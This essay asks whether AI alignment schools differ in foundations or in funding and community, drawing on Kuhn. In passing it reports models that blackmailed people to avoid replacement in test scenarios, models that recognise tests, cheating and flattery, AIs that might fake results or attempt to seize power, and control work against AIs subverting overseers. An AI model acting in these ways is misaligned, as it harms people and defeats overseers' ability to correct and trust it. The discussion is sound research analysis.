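# Do the schools of AI alignment differ in their foundations, or in community and funding?

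## The apparent schools of alignment and what would make them paradigms

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or act on acceptable values. Its pioneers started before deep learning (training large neural networks on data) became the usual way to build AI. They had no powerful systems to experiment on, so they worked mostly with mathematics and philosophical argument. As neural networks improved, AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind formed alignment teams that ran experiments on trained models. Both approaches continue, alongside newer ones.

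People who describe the field usually divide it into schools. A school here means a group of researchers whom others commonly name together, whatever unites them. Its members pursue one or more research agendas, each a line of work with its own problem, method and account of how success would reduce risk. The table lists eight commonly named schools. Its last column records habits, and every row has exceptions.

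| School | Aim | Usual employers and venues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Work out what agency, goals and sound reasoning are, in terms that hold for systems far more capable than today's | At first the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit; now mainly small groups and independent researchers. Posts on the Alignment Forum, some formal papers |
| Empirical work on trained models | Find out by experiment how models come to misbehave and which training methods prevent it | AI companies, universities, nonprofits such as Truthful AI. Preprints, machine-learning conferences, company websites |
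| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities. Preprints, conferences, company websites |
| Scalable oversight | Let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check, for example by having two AIs debate the answer | AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute. Preprints, conferences |
| Control | Get useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers | Redwood Research (a nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies. Preprints, Alignment Forum |
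| Assistance games | Model the AI as a helper that is uncertain what people want and learns it from them | Universities, Berkeley above all. Machine-learning conferences |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Obtain AI outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification | Nonprofits and academic groups, several with money from ARIA, a British government research agency. Preprints, position papers |
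| Multi-agent approaches | Keep the interactions of many AIs and people from going wrong | Universities, Google DeepMind, small nonprofits. Academic conferences and journals |

This list doesn't follow a single principle. "Agent foundations" names a subject, "interpretability" a technique and "assistance games" a mathematical model, while people who work on control start from the precautionary assumption that the AI may be working against them. The schools also overlap in their employers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field's agendas, lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading of control, alongside Redwood and the British institute.

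*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps the field by stages of engineering work rather than by schools: assessing risks, defining what a system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. A theorist of agency and an interpretability researcher could both contribute to verification, yet they might disagree about what a successful verification would look like. A list of tasks doesn't show that disagreement.

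### Knowing a paper by its author

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi described how he classified new posts on the Alignment Forum, the public website where much alignment research first appears. He made his best guess from the author's name and some keywords, which usually pointed to a school. He identified the schools themselves by a researcher or laboratory, for example as Paul Christiano's kind of research or MIRI's work on "embedded agency", the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

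He contrasted this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Readers in that field don't much need to know who wrote a paper. The result is usually one of a few types, such as an algorithm, a lower bound (a proof that no method can solve the problem with fewer resources), or a proof that a problem is among the hardest in its class. A reader with basic training in the subject can interpret each type and see where it fits.

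Shimi thought that alignment, unlike complexity theory, lacks a paradigm. In his view, anyone who proposes a solution to alignment takes a position, often without stating it, on what sort of AI people will build and what it would mean for that AI to behave well. Christiano, in his proposal for training question-answering systems, assumes deep learning and equates good behaviour with following a person's considered judgement. MIRI's "logical inductors", algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, belong to a theory of embedded agents, where behaving well includes handling such uncertainty sensibly. Both may be sound work, but there is no obvious scale on which to compare them.

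Shimi did not want the whole field to adopt one paradigm. He argued that a complete theory of agency might take decades, and that settling on a definition of the problem now would cut off research into what the problem is.

His observation is one reader's report of his own habits, and it fits several explanations. An author's name may predict what a post says because the author thinks with a particular set of concepts, holds a particular forecast about AI, or works for an organisation that hires people to do one kind of research. Readers in mature fields also use names as a shortcut, though they can manage without them.

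### Schools before a first paradigm

This sense of "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who first applied the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to achievements that a scientific community accepts for a time as the foundation of its further practice. Such an achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Kuhn called research on those problems normal science.

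Kuhn argued that a field typically consists of competing schools before it has such an achievement. His main example is the study of light before Newton. One school took light to be particles given off by material bodies. Another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by an interaction between the medium and something that the eye emits. Each school drew support from a wider philosophy of nature and emphasized the optical effects that its own theory explained best. Its members patched the theory to cover the remaining effects or left them for later. Because there was no common body of belief, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to address rival schools as to describe nature.

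The study of electricity followed the same course in the first half of the eighteenth century. Some experimenters thought attraction and the production of charge by friction were the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Both groups had trouble explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of these experimenters read one another's work, and nearly all drew on the same mechanical philosophy. They reached agreement only when Benjamin Franklin and his successors produced a theory that explained almost all the effects about equally well.

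Kuhn still counted the members of these schools as scientists and credited all the optical schools with concepts and techniques that Newton later used.

The similarity to alignment is clear but limited. The opticians could observe the light they studied, while alignment researchers argue largely about systems that do not exist yet. Some of their disagreements may therefore be about what will happen, and those have no parallel in the history of optics.

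### Finding the community first

Kuhn later noticed that his account was circular. He had described a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm. Writers on alignment risk the same circularity if they call agent foundations a community because its members have their own concepts, and then cite that community as proof that the concepts amount to a paradigm.

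Kuhn proposed a remedy in a Postscript dated 1969, which he added to the second edition of 1970. The encyclopedia article *Thomas Kuhn* describes the Postscript as clarifying his notion of a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, without reference to paradigms, and only then studying its members' behaviour to find out what they share. Large groups such as chemists are easy to identify by the subject of their members' highest degrees, the professional societies they join and the journals they read. For small specialist groups, Kuhn recommended looking at who attends special conferences, who receives drafts before publication, who corresponds with whom and who cites whom. He expected this to yield communities of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes far fewer, and added that the ablest scientists usually belong to several, at once or in succession.

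Alignment schools are about this size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, estimates that control has the equivalent of 5 to 50 full-time staff. Workshops, shared drafts and citations would very probably reveal clusters of researchers. But people who share only a funder also meet, exchange drafts and cite each other, so the clusters would not show which explanation is right. The evidence for that has to come from the second step.

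In the Postscript, Kuhn also withdrew a claim that people often rely on when they call alignment "pre-paradigmatic". He had linked a field's becoming mature to its acquiring a first paradigm. He now held that members of every scientific community, including early schools, share the kinds of things he had called a paradigm. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, which lets practitioners identify challenging puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions and makes them confident that a clever enough person will succeed. Alignment as a whole could therefore lack a common paradigm while each school has its own, or while several schools share most of theirs.

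Disagreement about deep matters does not by itself split a community in two either. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared tools, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions, and could use them together while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. On Kuhn's view, how much agreement a community needs depends on what its members do. Two alignment researchers might disagree about whether a language model "really" has goals and still design the same experiment, interpret its result the same way and choose the same next step. Their disagreement would be philosophical and would not put them in different schools.

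### What the members of a community share

Because readers had found so many meanings in "paradigm", Kuhn introduced a new term, the disciplinary matrix, for everything that explains why specialists communicate easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. He described four main parts and said that there were others:

- Symbolic generalisations are formulas, or sentences that could easily become formulas, which members use without dispute. Ohm's law, I = V/R, is one. Such a formula can be partly a law and partly a definition: to accept Ohm's law, physicists had to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", which is why, according to Kuhn, many resisted it strenuously.
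- Models are shared pictures of what there is, or of what it resembles. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as tiny elastic billiard balls in random motion. A model gives its users analogies, and it affects which explanations they will accept.
- Values are standards for judging work, such as the demand for accurate predictions. People can share a value and apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, whereas Bohr expected ordinary research to remove it.
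- Exemplars are concrete solved problems that students learn to imitate. Every physicist starts with the inclined plane and the conical pendulum.

Kuhn considered exemplars the most novel part of his account. Students who understand every line of a textbook chapter often cannot do the exercises at the end because they cannot see a new problem as like one already solved. Scientists use this same ability to make discoveries. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating the water like Huygens' pendulum. Kuhn added that neighbouring communities differ mainly in their exemplars. Physicists who study solids and physicists who study fields both use the Schrödinger equation, but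 they share only its elementary applications.

For alignment, this suggests asking what solved problem newcomers to each school learn to copy. Empirical work has at least one candidate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 17 outputs on the subject. Several vary the original experiment, for example by training on harmless-looking cheating or aesthetic preferences, or by using models that reason at length before answering. Researchers use an exemplar this way, but they also use a fashionable result this way, and after only one year we can't tell which this is.

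### Five kinds of difference

What separates two schools could be any of five things, alone or mixed.

Two schools differ in their foundations when they disagree about what the problem is, which concepts describe it or what counts as evidence, and no single observation would settle the disagreement. For example, they may disagree about whether experiments on today's models can provide any evidence about far more capable systems. Kuhn (1962) observed that schools which disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution will "talk through each other". Each school meets most of its own standards and fails some of its opponent's, and they end up debating which problems it is more important to have solved.

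Some differences between agendas are empirical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's agenda. *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview with a co-author, covers the agenda's assumptions, including that AI development continues along its present lines and that capabilities grow approximately continuously. Less cautious work on language models depends on more assumptions. *Inoculation prompting* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes a method of prompting mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not spread. Its listed assumptions include that language models might scale to general intelligence and that a model would have difficulty deceiving people at the first attempt. Someone who rejects an agenda's assumptions has a reason to choose another, but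 may still accept its concepts.

A difference of values here means a disagreement about which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable. For example, one researcher may want a method that works in the worst case, while another accepts one that works in most cases. Such a difference is easy to mistake for an empirical one, because a researcher may plan for the worst case out of caution or because they think it is likely.

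Verbal differences disappear when the parties replace a contested word with plain descriptions. One person may use "an aligned model" to mean a model that follows its instructions, and another to mean a system that would still act well if it became far more powerful than its makers. Each might accept the other's claim once both had explained what they meant. Shared wording can also hide disagreement. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) groups 24 agendas under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and people who accept that statement could still reject each other's idea of a solution.

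Social differences are differences in who funds researchers, who hires them, where they publish and how they write. These can correlate with beliefs through selection, when people join groups whose views they already share, or through influence, when they adopt a group's views after joining.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations on three questions.

| If the schools differ mainly in | Would agreement on the facts bring agreement on an agenda? | Does a researcher's work change with a new employer? | Does the dispute survive translation into plain words? |
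|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | No | The topic may change; the concepts and standards of evidence stay | Yes, and it becomes clearer |
| Empirical beliefs | Yes, for people with similar skills | Only if the move brings new evidence | Yes, until the evidence arrives |
| Values | No | Little, unless the new employer forbids the old work | Yes, as a dispute about what to aim for |
| Words | They largely agree already | The vocabulary changes more than the work | No |
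| Social position | No, because money and colleagues still pull them apart | Yes, and stated beliefs may follow | Often there is little dispute to translate |

Nobody can bring two researchers to agree on every fact, but we can ask what they would work on if they were sure that today's training methods would lead to human-level AI. A theorist who would turn to experiments has an empirical disagreement with the experimenters. If the theorist would carry on as before, the disagreement is more likely to be about foundations or values. Asking both sides about a safeguard's failure rate can help to tell which. People with different values can agree that the safeguard fails once in a thousand trials but disagree about whether that is good enough, while people with different foundations may not agree that the figure measures anything relevant. What researchers do when evidence arrives is a better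 guide than their answers to hypothetical questions.

Kuhn warned that people who have learned their terms from different exemplars cannot translate between them just by stipulating definitions, because they already sort the world differently before they speak. He advised them to find the words that cause trouble only between groups, fall back on everyday language, and try to predict what the other side would say about a given case. He imagined how the chemists Proust and Berthollet could have argued, without the word "element", about whether compounds have fixed proportions. Their sentences would be long, but each could learn why the other's account seemed to explain something. If two alignment researchers can predict each other's answers in this way and still disagree, their dispute is more than verbal.

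Changes of employer are the hardest evidence to interpret. A researcher who moves to an AI company and begins running experiments may have adopted the company's outlook or may have moved because their views had already changed. It helps to know when their views changed and whether the new views lasted after they left. Social causes can also lead to foundational differences. In Kuhn's account, scientists acquire their exemplars through training by members of an existing community. A funder could therefore create a school by paying for its first jobs, and ten years later its members might hold concepts and standards of evidence that they would keep even if the money stopped.

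## The case that the schools rest on different foundations

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agency, said in *The Plan* (2021) that alignment researchers lack the right "frames" for their problem. He meant that nobody yet knows which questions matter most, which approximations work, what is safe to ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. People who put satellites into orbit know all of these things and are fairly confident that their answers will hold for the next mission. Alignment researchers have answers too, but Wentworth expects most of those answers to fail on new kinds of system.

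*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) applies Kuhn's description of the early opticians to alignment. It tells newcomers that they will have to spend much of their time explaining their frames, because they cannot assume readers share them.

Wentworth's position doesn't depend on a belief that powerful AI is far away. His median estimate in 2021 was 10 to 15 years, and he said he would change strategy only if the time left fell to about 18 to 24 months. Persuading him to expect powerful AI in five years would therefore not have moved him to another school, which is what a difference in foundations predicts. With only two years left, he would have moved, spending a few more months on his theoretical work and then mainly applying it to interpretability.

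### The disciplinary matrix, part by part

Kuhn's disciplinary matrix, his list of what members of a scientific community share, allows a closer comparison of agent foundations and empirical alignment work.

The two schools have different models, in Kuhn's sense of pictures of what exists. Wentworth studies agents in general, including cats, bacteria, organisations and markets as well as trained networks, and he asks whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a goal. Empirical researchers usually study a particular language model. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes a language model as a predictor of text from which further training draws out a "persona". A misaligned persona might come from fiction about AI, in which case it tends to be easy to spot. It might also come from the model's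 guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, which would be far more dangerous. One language model can express several personas, so it may not have a single set of goals.

But Hubinger also thinks that enough reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks, such as running a company, would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. He applies the empirical school's view to today's models and something close to the theorists' view to later ones.

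The formal tools differ as well. A typical result in theoretical work is a regret bound, a limit on how much reward a learner loses because it has to discover how its environment works. *Dimensional regret without resets* starts from an earlier bound that depends on γ, the weight the learner gives to each moment relative to the one before. For a far-sighted learner, 1 − γ is close to zero. The earlier bound behaves like √(1 − γ) if the learner can start afresh after each episode, but only like ∛(1 − γ) if it can't. When 1 − γ is one in a million, these are 0.001 and 0.01, so the guarantee without fresh starts is about ten times weaker, leaving constants aside. The new theorem covers learners that can't start afresh, and its bound depends on how hard the environment is to learn, in a technical sense, rather than on how many states and actions it has. The theorem assumes that the environment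 contains no traps, meaning mistakes that the learner can never undo.

Empirical researchers have formulas of their own. One is "performance gap recovered", which they use to study how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model:

PGR = (strong model with weak supervision − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% under its supervision, and the same model scores 80% when trained on correct answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which experimenters have and withhold from the supervisor, but nobody would have them for a task that no human can check.

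A member of either school could check the other's arithmetic. Each could also object that the other's formula assumes away the difficulty, because the theorem excludes irreversible mistakes and the measurement requires known correct answers.

The schools' values, meaning their standards for judging work, are closer than they look. Both want results that hold for systems nobody has built yet, but they disagree about what makes a result likely to hold. Wentworth illustrates this with modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living things to divide into semi-independent parts. An experimenter could train many networks, measure how modular each one is and fit a curve. Wentworth expects the curve to work until someone builds a network outside the range of the data. He would rather have a proof-like argument showing which conditions produce modules and why, so that others can adapt it when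 the conditions change. He also wants experiments, and holds that a theory that fails in practice leaves the confusion in place. But he rejects repeated improvement against a stand-in measure of alignment, which he compares to trying to reach the moon by extending the range of gliders.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, uses such measures. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he calls his team's main measure very imperfect but the best available, and says it has been useful for deciding what to fix.

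The schools differ most in their exemplars. Wentworth takes his from outside the field: he wants an instrument that would do for abstractions what the thermometer did for heat, and he cites the transistor as a device that was hard to build once and much easier to vary afterwards. Theorists also disagree about how to interpret the same problem. MIRI studied "tiling agents", agents that build copies of themselves, by asking what one proof system can prove about its successor. Wentworth sees the same problem as a first model of evolution, and would add small errors to the copies and compare the outcome with biology.

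Empirical researchers have exemplars from alignment itself. One is Anthropic's work on reducing "agentic misalignment", in which models in test scenarios harmed people, for instance by blackmail, to avoid being replaced. Leike reports that after his team added a few kinds of training data aimed at the problem, the rate of this behavior fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately misalign to check whether a method detects or repairs the fault. A student can copy either procedure. By this test, empirical work looks more like a Kuhnian paradigm than agent foundations does, which fits Wentworth's 2021 estimate that a workable paradigm for agency was about five years away.

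### Engineering and philosophy

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a similar division in *More is different for AI* (2022). The approach he called Engineering starts from problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The approach he called Philosophy starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system.

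Steinhardt found that engineers and philosophers agree on some conclusions for different reasons. Both think misaligned objectives are an important problem, but engineers point to cases such as Facebook's recommendation system, while philosophers point to conceptual arguments about superintelligence. They also choose different problems. An engineer may work on the errors of self-driving cars, but a philosopher expects more data to fix those and worries instead about situations where people could not provide the right data even in principle. In Steinhardt's experience, committed members of each camp consider most of the other's work confused or irrelevant.

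He began mostly on the Engineering side but came to think the Engineering view undermines its own rejection of thought experiments. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so someone who takes that history seriously should expect future systems to fail in ways no present system does. Thought experiments are one way to look for those failures. He still thought the Philosophy side undervalued data, because experimental findings often generalize surprisingly far.

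Steinhardt's account is good evidence that the division exists, but his own change of mind suggests it can be bridged. He gave weight to the other side's methods partly because of what he had observed in machine learning since 2011. That could not have happened if the two sides had entirely separate standards of evidence.

### What a good safety test is evidence for

The dispute is sharpest when a current model does well in a safety test. Leike's team uses automated auditing, in which one AI, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test could prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from the previous May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.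 Leike's team also considered whether models behave well because they recognise a test. When the team removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned.

Leike says that aligning a superintelligence remains an unsolved problem and that researchers are still working in "easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. The good result matters to him because he wants to first build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. People could still check this AI's work, and it would then help align its successors. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, success with the current one is evidence about the next.

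Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, deny that such evidence can establish that alignment will work on an AI able to kill everyone. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can test their ideas only before such an AI exists, but the ideas have to work on the first attempt afterward. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that he did not consider alignment impossible, and that people might manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. To illustrate why it could take so long, he cited a simple neural network component that works much better than its complicated predecessor but took researchers decades to find. He expected the first critical attempt at alignment to rely on the equivalent of the older component.

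In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the pseudonymous forum author plex adds a reason why testing might stop working. Experimenters normally assume that they can safely repeat an experiment and that their subject is not faking the data or trying to persuade them of something. A sufficiently capable AI could violate all of these assumptions.

The disagreement can be stated in one line of probability theory. Call a model "safe" if it, or a much more capable successor trained in the same way, would remain safe, and "dangerous" otherwise. After the model passes a test,

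odds that it is safe = earlier odds × (chance that a safe model passes ÷ chance that a dangerous model passes)

Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 50%. Each pass then roughly doubles the odds that the model is safe, and ten independent passes multiply them by more than 900. If a dangerous model would pass 98% of the time, because it is still too weak to misbehave or has learned what testers want to see, ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.1. Both sides can accept the formula and the test result but disagree about how likely a dangerous model is to pass.

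They also disagree about the prior odds that an AI that acts friendly has dangerous goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This works for colleagues because we already know that very few are poisoners. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that most of the goals that could make an AI model play a friendly role would have terrible results if a powerful system pursued them. The three critics are from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

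### Whether a further observation would settle it

Examples of AIs behaving badly don't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery as signs that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the cases support a theory of human-like drives instead. They add that nobody can, in practice, test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence. A commenter replied that some of the relevant behaviours will not appear until systems are very capable, and that an argument can be valid before anyone can test its conclusion. That is true, but it doesn't show that the argument's premises are correct.

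Researchers can do more about the chance that a dangerous model passes. They can estimate it directly with model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned. If auditors catch 95 out of 100, the chance is about 5% for models of that kind. Hubinger also hopes that interpretability will help. A more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it would get better at not thinking about the pretence. A sceptic can still object that nobody can build a model organism as capable as the system in question. Hubinger accepts much of this. He thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is little evidence about the hard cases because the misalignment found so far has been easy to detect, with models often writing out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

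Yet evidence has changed his view on one part of the question. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training on text prediction alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at sufficient scale. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models kept acting as predictors. He did not think this experience addressed the danger he had rated highest, at 20–25%, which comes from rewarding models for results in long tasks. In his view, developers have hardly begun that kind of training.

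A failed attempt by an AI to seize power might not settle the dispute. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a discussion in which a commenter who defends the book's argument grants that a weaker system might try this with a 10% chance of success, which would give people a warning. The commenter still holds that a system with a 95% chance would be in a significantly new situation, so handling the first would not show that people could handle the second. The commenter attributes the remaining disagreement to a brute difference in intuition.

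Slow, smooth growth in capability would help Leike's case. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment has become much easier than expected because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage, which leaves room to fail and learn. But Yudkowsky and Soares say speed is not what matters, comparing AIs to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once grown, whether they matured quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature. The analogy still shows that Yudkowsky and Soares would keep their position even if they lost the argument about speed.

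Some of the dispute is about the burden of proof. When a commenter asked plex for evidence that present methods would fail on more capable models, another asked for evidence that they would succeed. Which side should have to prove its case depends on how much risk is acceptable. Some of the dispute is also about the word "alignment", which can mean good behaviour in a product or safety at any level of capability. Clarifying the word doesn't end the argument. Leike, for example, accepts the distinction and still regards progress on products as a route to the harder goal.

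Observations can narrow the disagreement, as they did for Hubinger. But no observation anyone could make before the strongest systems exist would force both sides to agree about them, and on the pessimists' view the decisive observation would come too late to use. This disagreement is therefore the best example of a difference in foundations between alignment researchers.

The forum essay *Disagreements about Alignment* starts from the same difficulty. In most sciences, rival theories make different predictions and experiments gradually decide between them, so nobody has to organise a debate about foundations. Alignment agendas may differ only in what they predict about systems that nobody can test yet. Researchers therefore range from those who think that success on weaker systems would show how to align the strongest to those who think it would tell us nothing. The essay proposes that researchers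 deliberately work towards agreement on conditionals of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped to align a system as capable as people", which they could accept while doubting that the agenda will succeed. They would write out their assumptions, invite others to attack them, and perhaps hold a conference to do so.

### When the thing to align is not a single agent

Despite their differences, theorists and experimenters mostly agree that the thing to align is an AI system. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a guide for theorists, limits the core technical problem to minds and their design, excluding anything social. Some writers think this focus on the AI system is mistaken.

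Grietzer (2024) argues in *The problem with the word "alignment"* that the usual vocabulary of alignment creates bias and confusion. Grietzer writes for the AI Objectives Institute, which wants AI to support human autonomy and flourishing. *Why "solving alignment" is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper on how to achieve geopolitical stability or a permanently happy marriage. One contributor to LessWrong, the forum linked to the Alignment Forum, proposes aligning civilisation instead of a superintelligence. The contributor argues that the entities best at solving problems, those best at seizing power and those that actually control what happens may all be different, and that earlier writers on AI risk wrongly assumed one machine would be all three.

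This position has mild and strong versions. In the mild version, a commenter on plex's essay suggested watching AI companies and coordinated clusters of AIs rather than individual models. Another pointed out that how well aligned a model has to be depends on its surroundings, since surveillance like that used for nuclear weapons could provide some of the protection that plex expected from the model. Both commenters still want to prevent a catastrophe, and evidence about which safeguards work could change their minds. Wentworth could easily fit this version into his theory, in which organisations and markets are already agents.

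He could not accommodate the comparison with marriage so easily. Giving one partner the right goals doesn't make a marriage succeed, and each partner may change what the other wants. If alignment is like that, a theorem about a single agent and an audit of a single model both describe the wrong thing, however good they are. Two people could agree on every forecast about AI capabilities and still disagree about this. That disagreement is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks the schools differ only in their forecasts.

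### Five philosophical questions

Alex Chalmers made a broader version of the argument in May 2026. In Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, he claimed that most AI disputes concern futures nobody has seen, so that evidence cannot settle them and people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or group loyalty. His five questions are:

- whether language models can be conscious
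- whether governments should regulate AI before harm occurs
- whether more capable systems tend to be better aligned
- whether language models can produce new explanations
- whether AI will replace workers or assist them

The third question divides alignment researchers most directly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that intelligence and goals are independent, so greater capability does not improve a system's goals. Chalmers's colleague Harry Law accepts this independence in principle but thinks it is a poor guide to the systems people are building. A language model has to represent what people praise and condemn to predict a passage of moral reasoning, so it already contains something of human values before developers start to shape its behaviour. Law and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind think that much of the older argument assumes AI like that of the 2010s, when designers expected to give a system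 an explicit objective from outside.

Chalmers also says that people's answers to the five questions are correlated, although they don't logically have to be. People who favour early regulation, for example, often think that intelligence and goals are independent. He attributes the correlation to temperament, such as whether someone trusts formal argument more than accumulated practice.

He presents no data on these correlations, and most of his questions concern AI in general. The third is also less purely philosophical than his title suggests. Experiments bear on whether a trained model acts like a predictor or like an agent with a fixed objective, as Hubinger's revised estimate shows, but they can't settle how far to trust that finding for a system trained in a different way. And if temperament does explain which position people take, it would be a cause of foundational differences, not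 an alternative explanation.

### Whether a shared goal is enough

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks his colleagues have drawn the wrong lesson from Kuhn. In his reading, a paradigm is an approach that has proved itself by solving problems that other groups already consider important. He therefore considers Wentworth's advice to spend a lot of effort explaining one's frame misguided. In his view, researchers should ask people in rival groups which problems they care about, then solve some of those with their own methods. He lists five people whose groups a researcher would have to impress, including Soares, Leike and Paul Christiano.

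Kwa also objects to the core of the case for different foundations, arguing that alignment researchers share a goal, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and disagree mostly about how to achieve it. Physicists who lack a shared frame, by contrast, may disagree about what progress is or what it means to explain something. Kwa thinks complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are a better comparison than Kuhn's sciences. He also expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with much of the work still to do after everyone understands the general picture. He points out that Kuhn's account rests largely on case studies, and asks for a study that defines terms such as "paradigm" well enough to test them on data.

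The comparison with Apollo shows that people who share a goal have to agree on what counts as success and on how to judge progress. Everyone involved in Apollo knew that success meant astronauts walking on the moon and returning alive. Engineers who disagreed about the route could test rockets and landing craft beforehand, and they largely agreed about what the tests showed. Alignment researchers don't agree about what their tests show. Leike counts a clean audit as progress towards the goal, while plex counts it as progress on a different problem.

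The goal is also less definite than Kwa describes. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* discusses a definition of "solving" the problem that does not assume AI systems are aligned in the usual sense. It also asks whether people who avoid building superintelligent agents, or who stay safe without gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, have permanently dealt with the problem. People who want to align institutions may not accept that the goal is to produce a machine.

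A shared goal is therefore not enough when the parties disagree about what would show that they had reached it. But Kwa's practical advice still holds, because it requires only a shared problem, and there is at least one candidate. Wentworth's list of open questions includes how to tell what goal a trained network has learned and compare it with the intended one. Hubinger wants interpretability methods that can find misalignment that behaviour doesn't reveal. A method that reliably found hidden goals in models built by other people would partly meet both needs. Theorists might still doubt that it would work on a superintelligence, but they would have to say which of its assumptions they expected to fail.

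## The case that most disagreement is about empirical questions

Researchers who share a goal may choose different agendas because they expect different things to happen. Someone who thinks powerful AI will arrive within five years and work much like today's language models has a good reason to experiment on those models, while someone who expects it in thirty years, from a design nobody has invented, has much less reason. The two can agree about what alignment is and what counts as evidence.

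On this view, most disputes in the field stem from disagreement about five factual questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how abruptly its abilities will grow as it reaches and passes human level (the question of "takeoff"), whether it will resemble today's language models, how training shapes a system's goals, and whether failures will appear early enough for people to correct them. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, breaks disputes about agendas into smaller questions of this kind. For example, whether MIRI's theoretical work is promising depends partly on whether agency has a simple core algorithm and whether the theorists can finish in time.

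### Shared premises and disputed hypotheses

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of the beliefs that lead researchers to different approaches. They began with some important premises that seemed uncontroversial among people working on AI safety:

- Orthogonality: intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal.
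- Complexity of value: what people care about has many parts, and no short formula captures them all.
- Goodhart's curse: a system that searches hard for whatever scores best on an imperfect measure tends to find the measure's mistakes. If a thousand plans are equally good and the measure adds a random error to each score, the winner is simply the plan with the largest error in its favour.
- High stakes: people will use AI in settings where its mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

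Anyone who accepts all four, whatever their school, has a reason to worry about a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal. But the list is two researchers' impression of their colleagues in 2019, and some of the agreement may be superficial, as Harry Law's view of orthogonality shows.

The disputed hypotheses concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Cottier and Shah define as a system that performs at least as well as any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. The table lists six of the disputed hypotheses.

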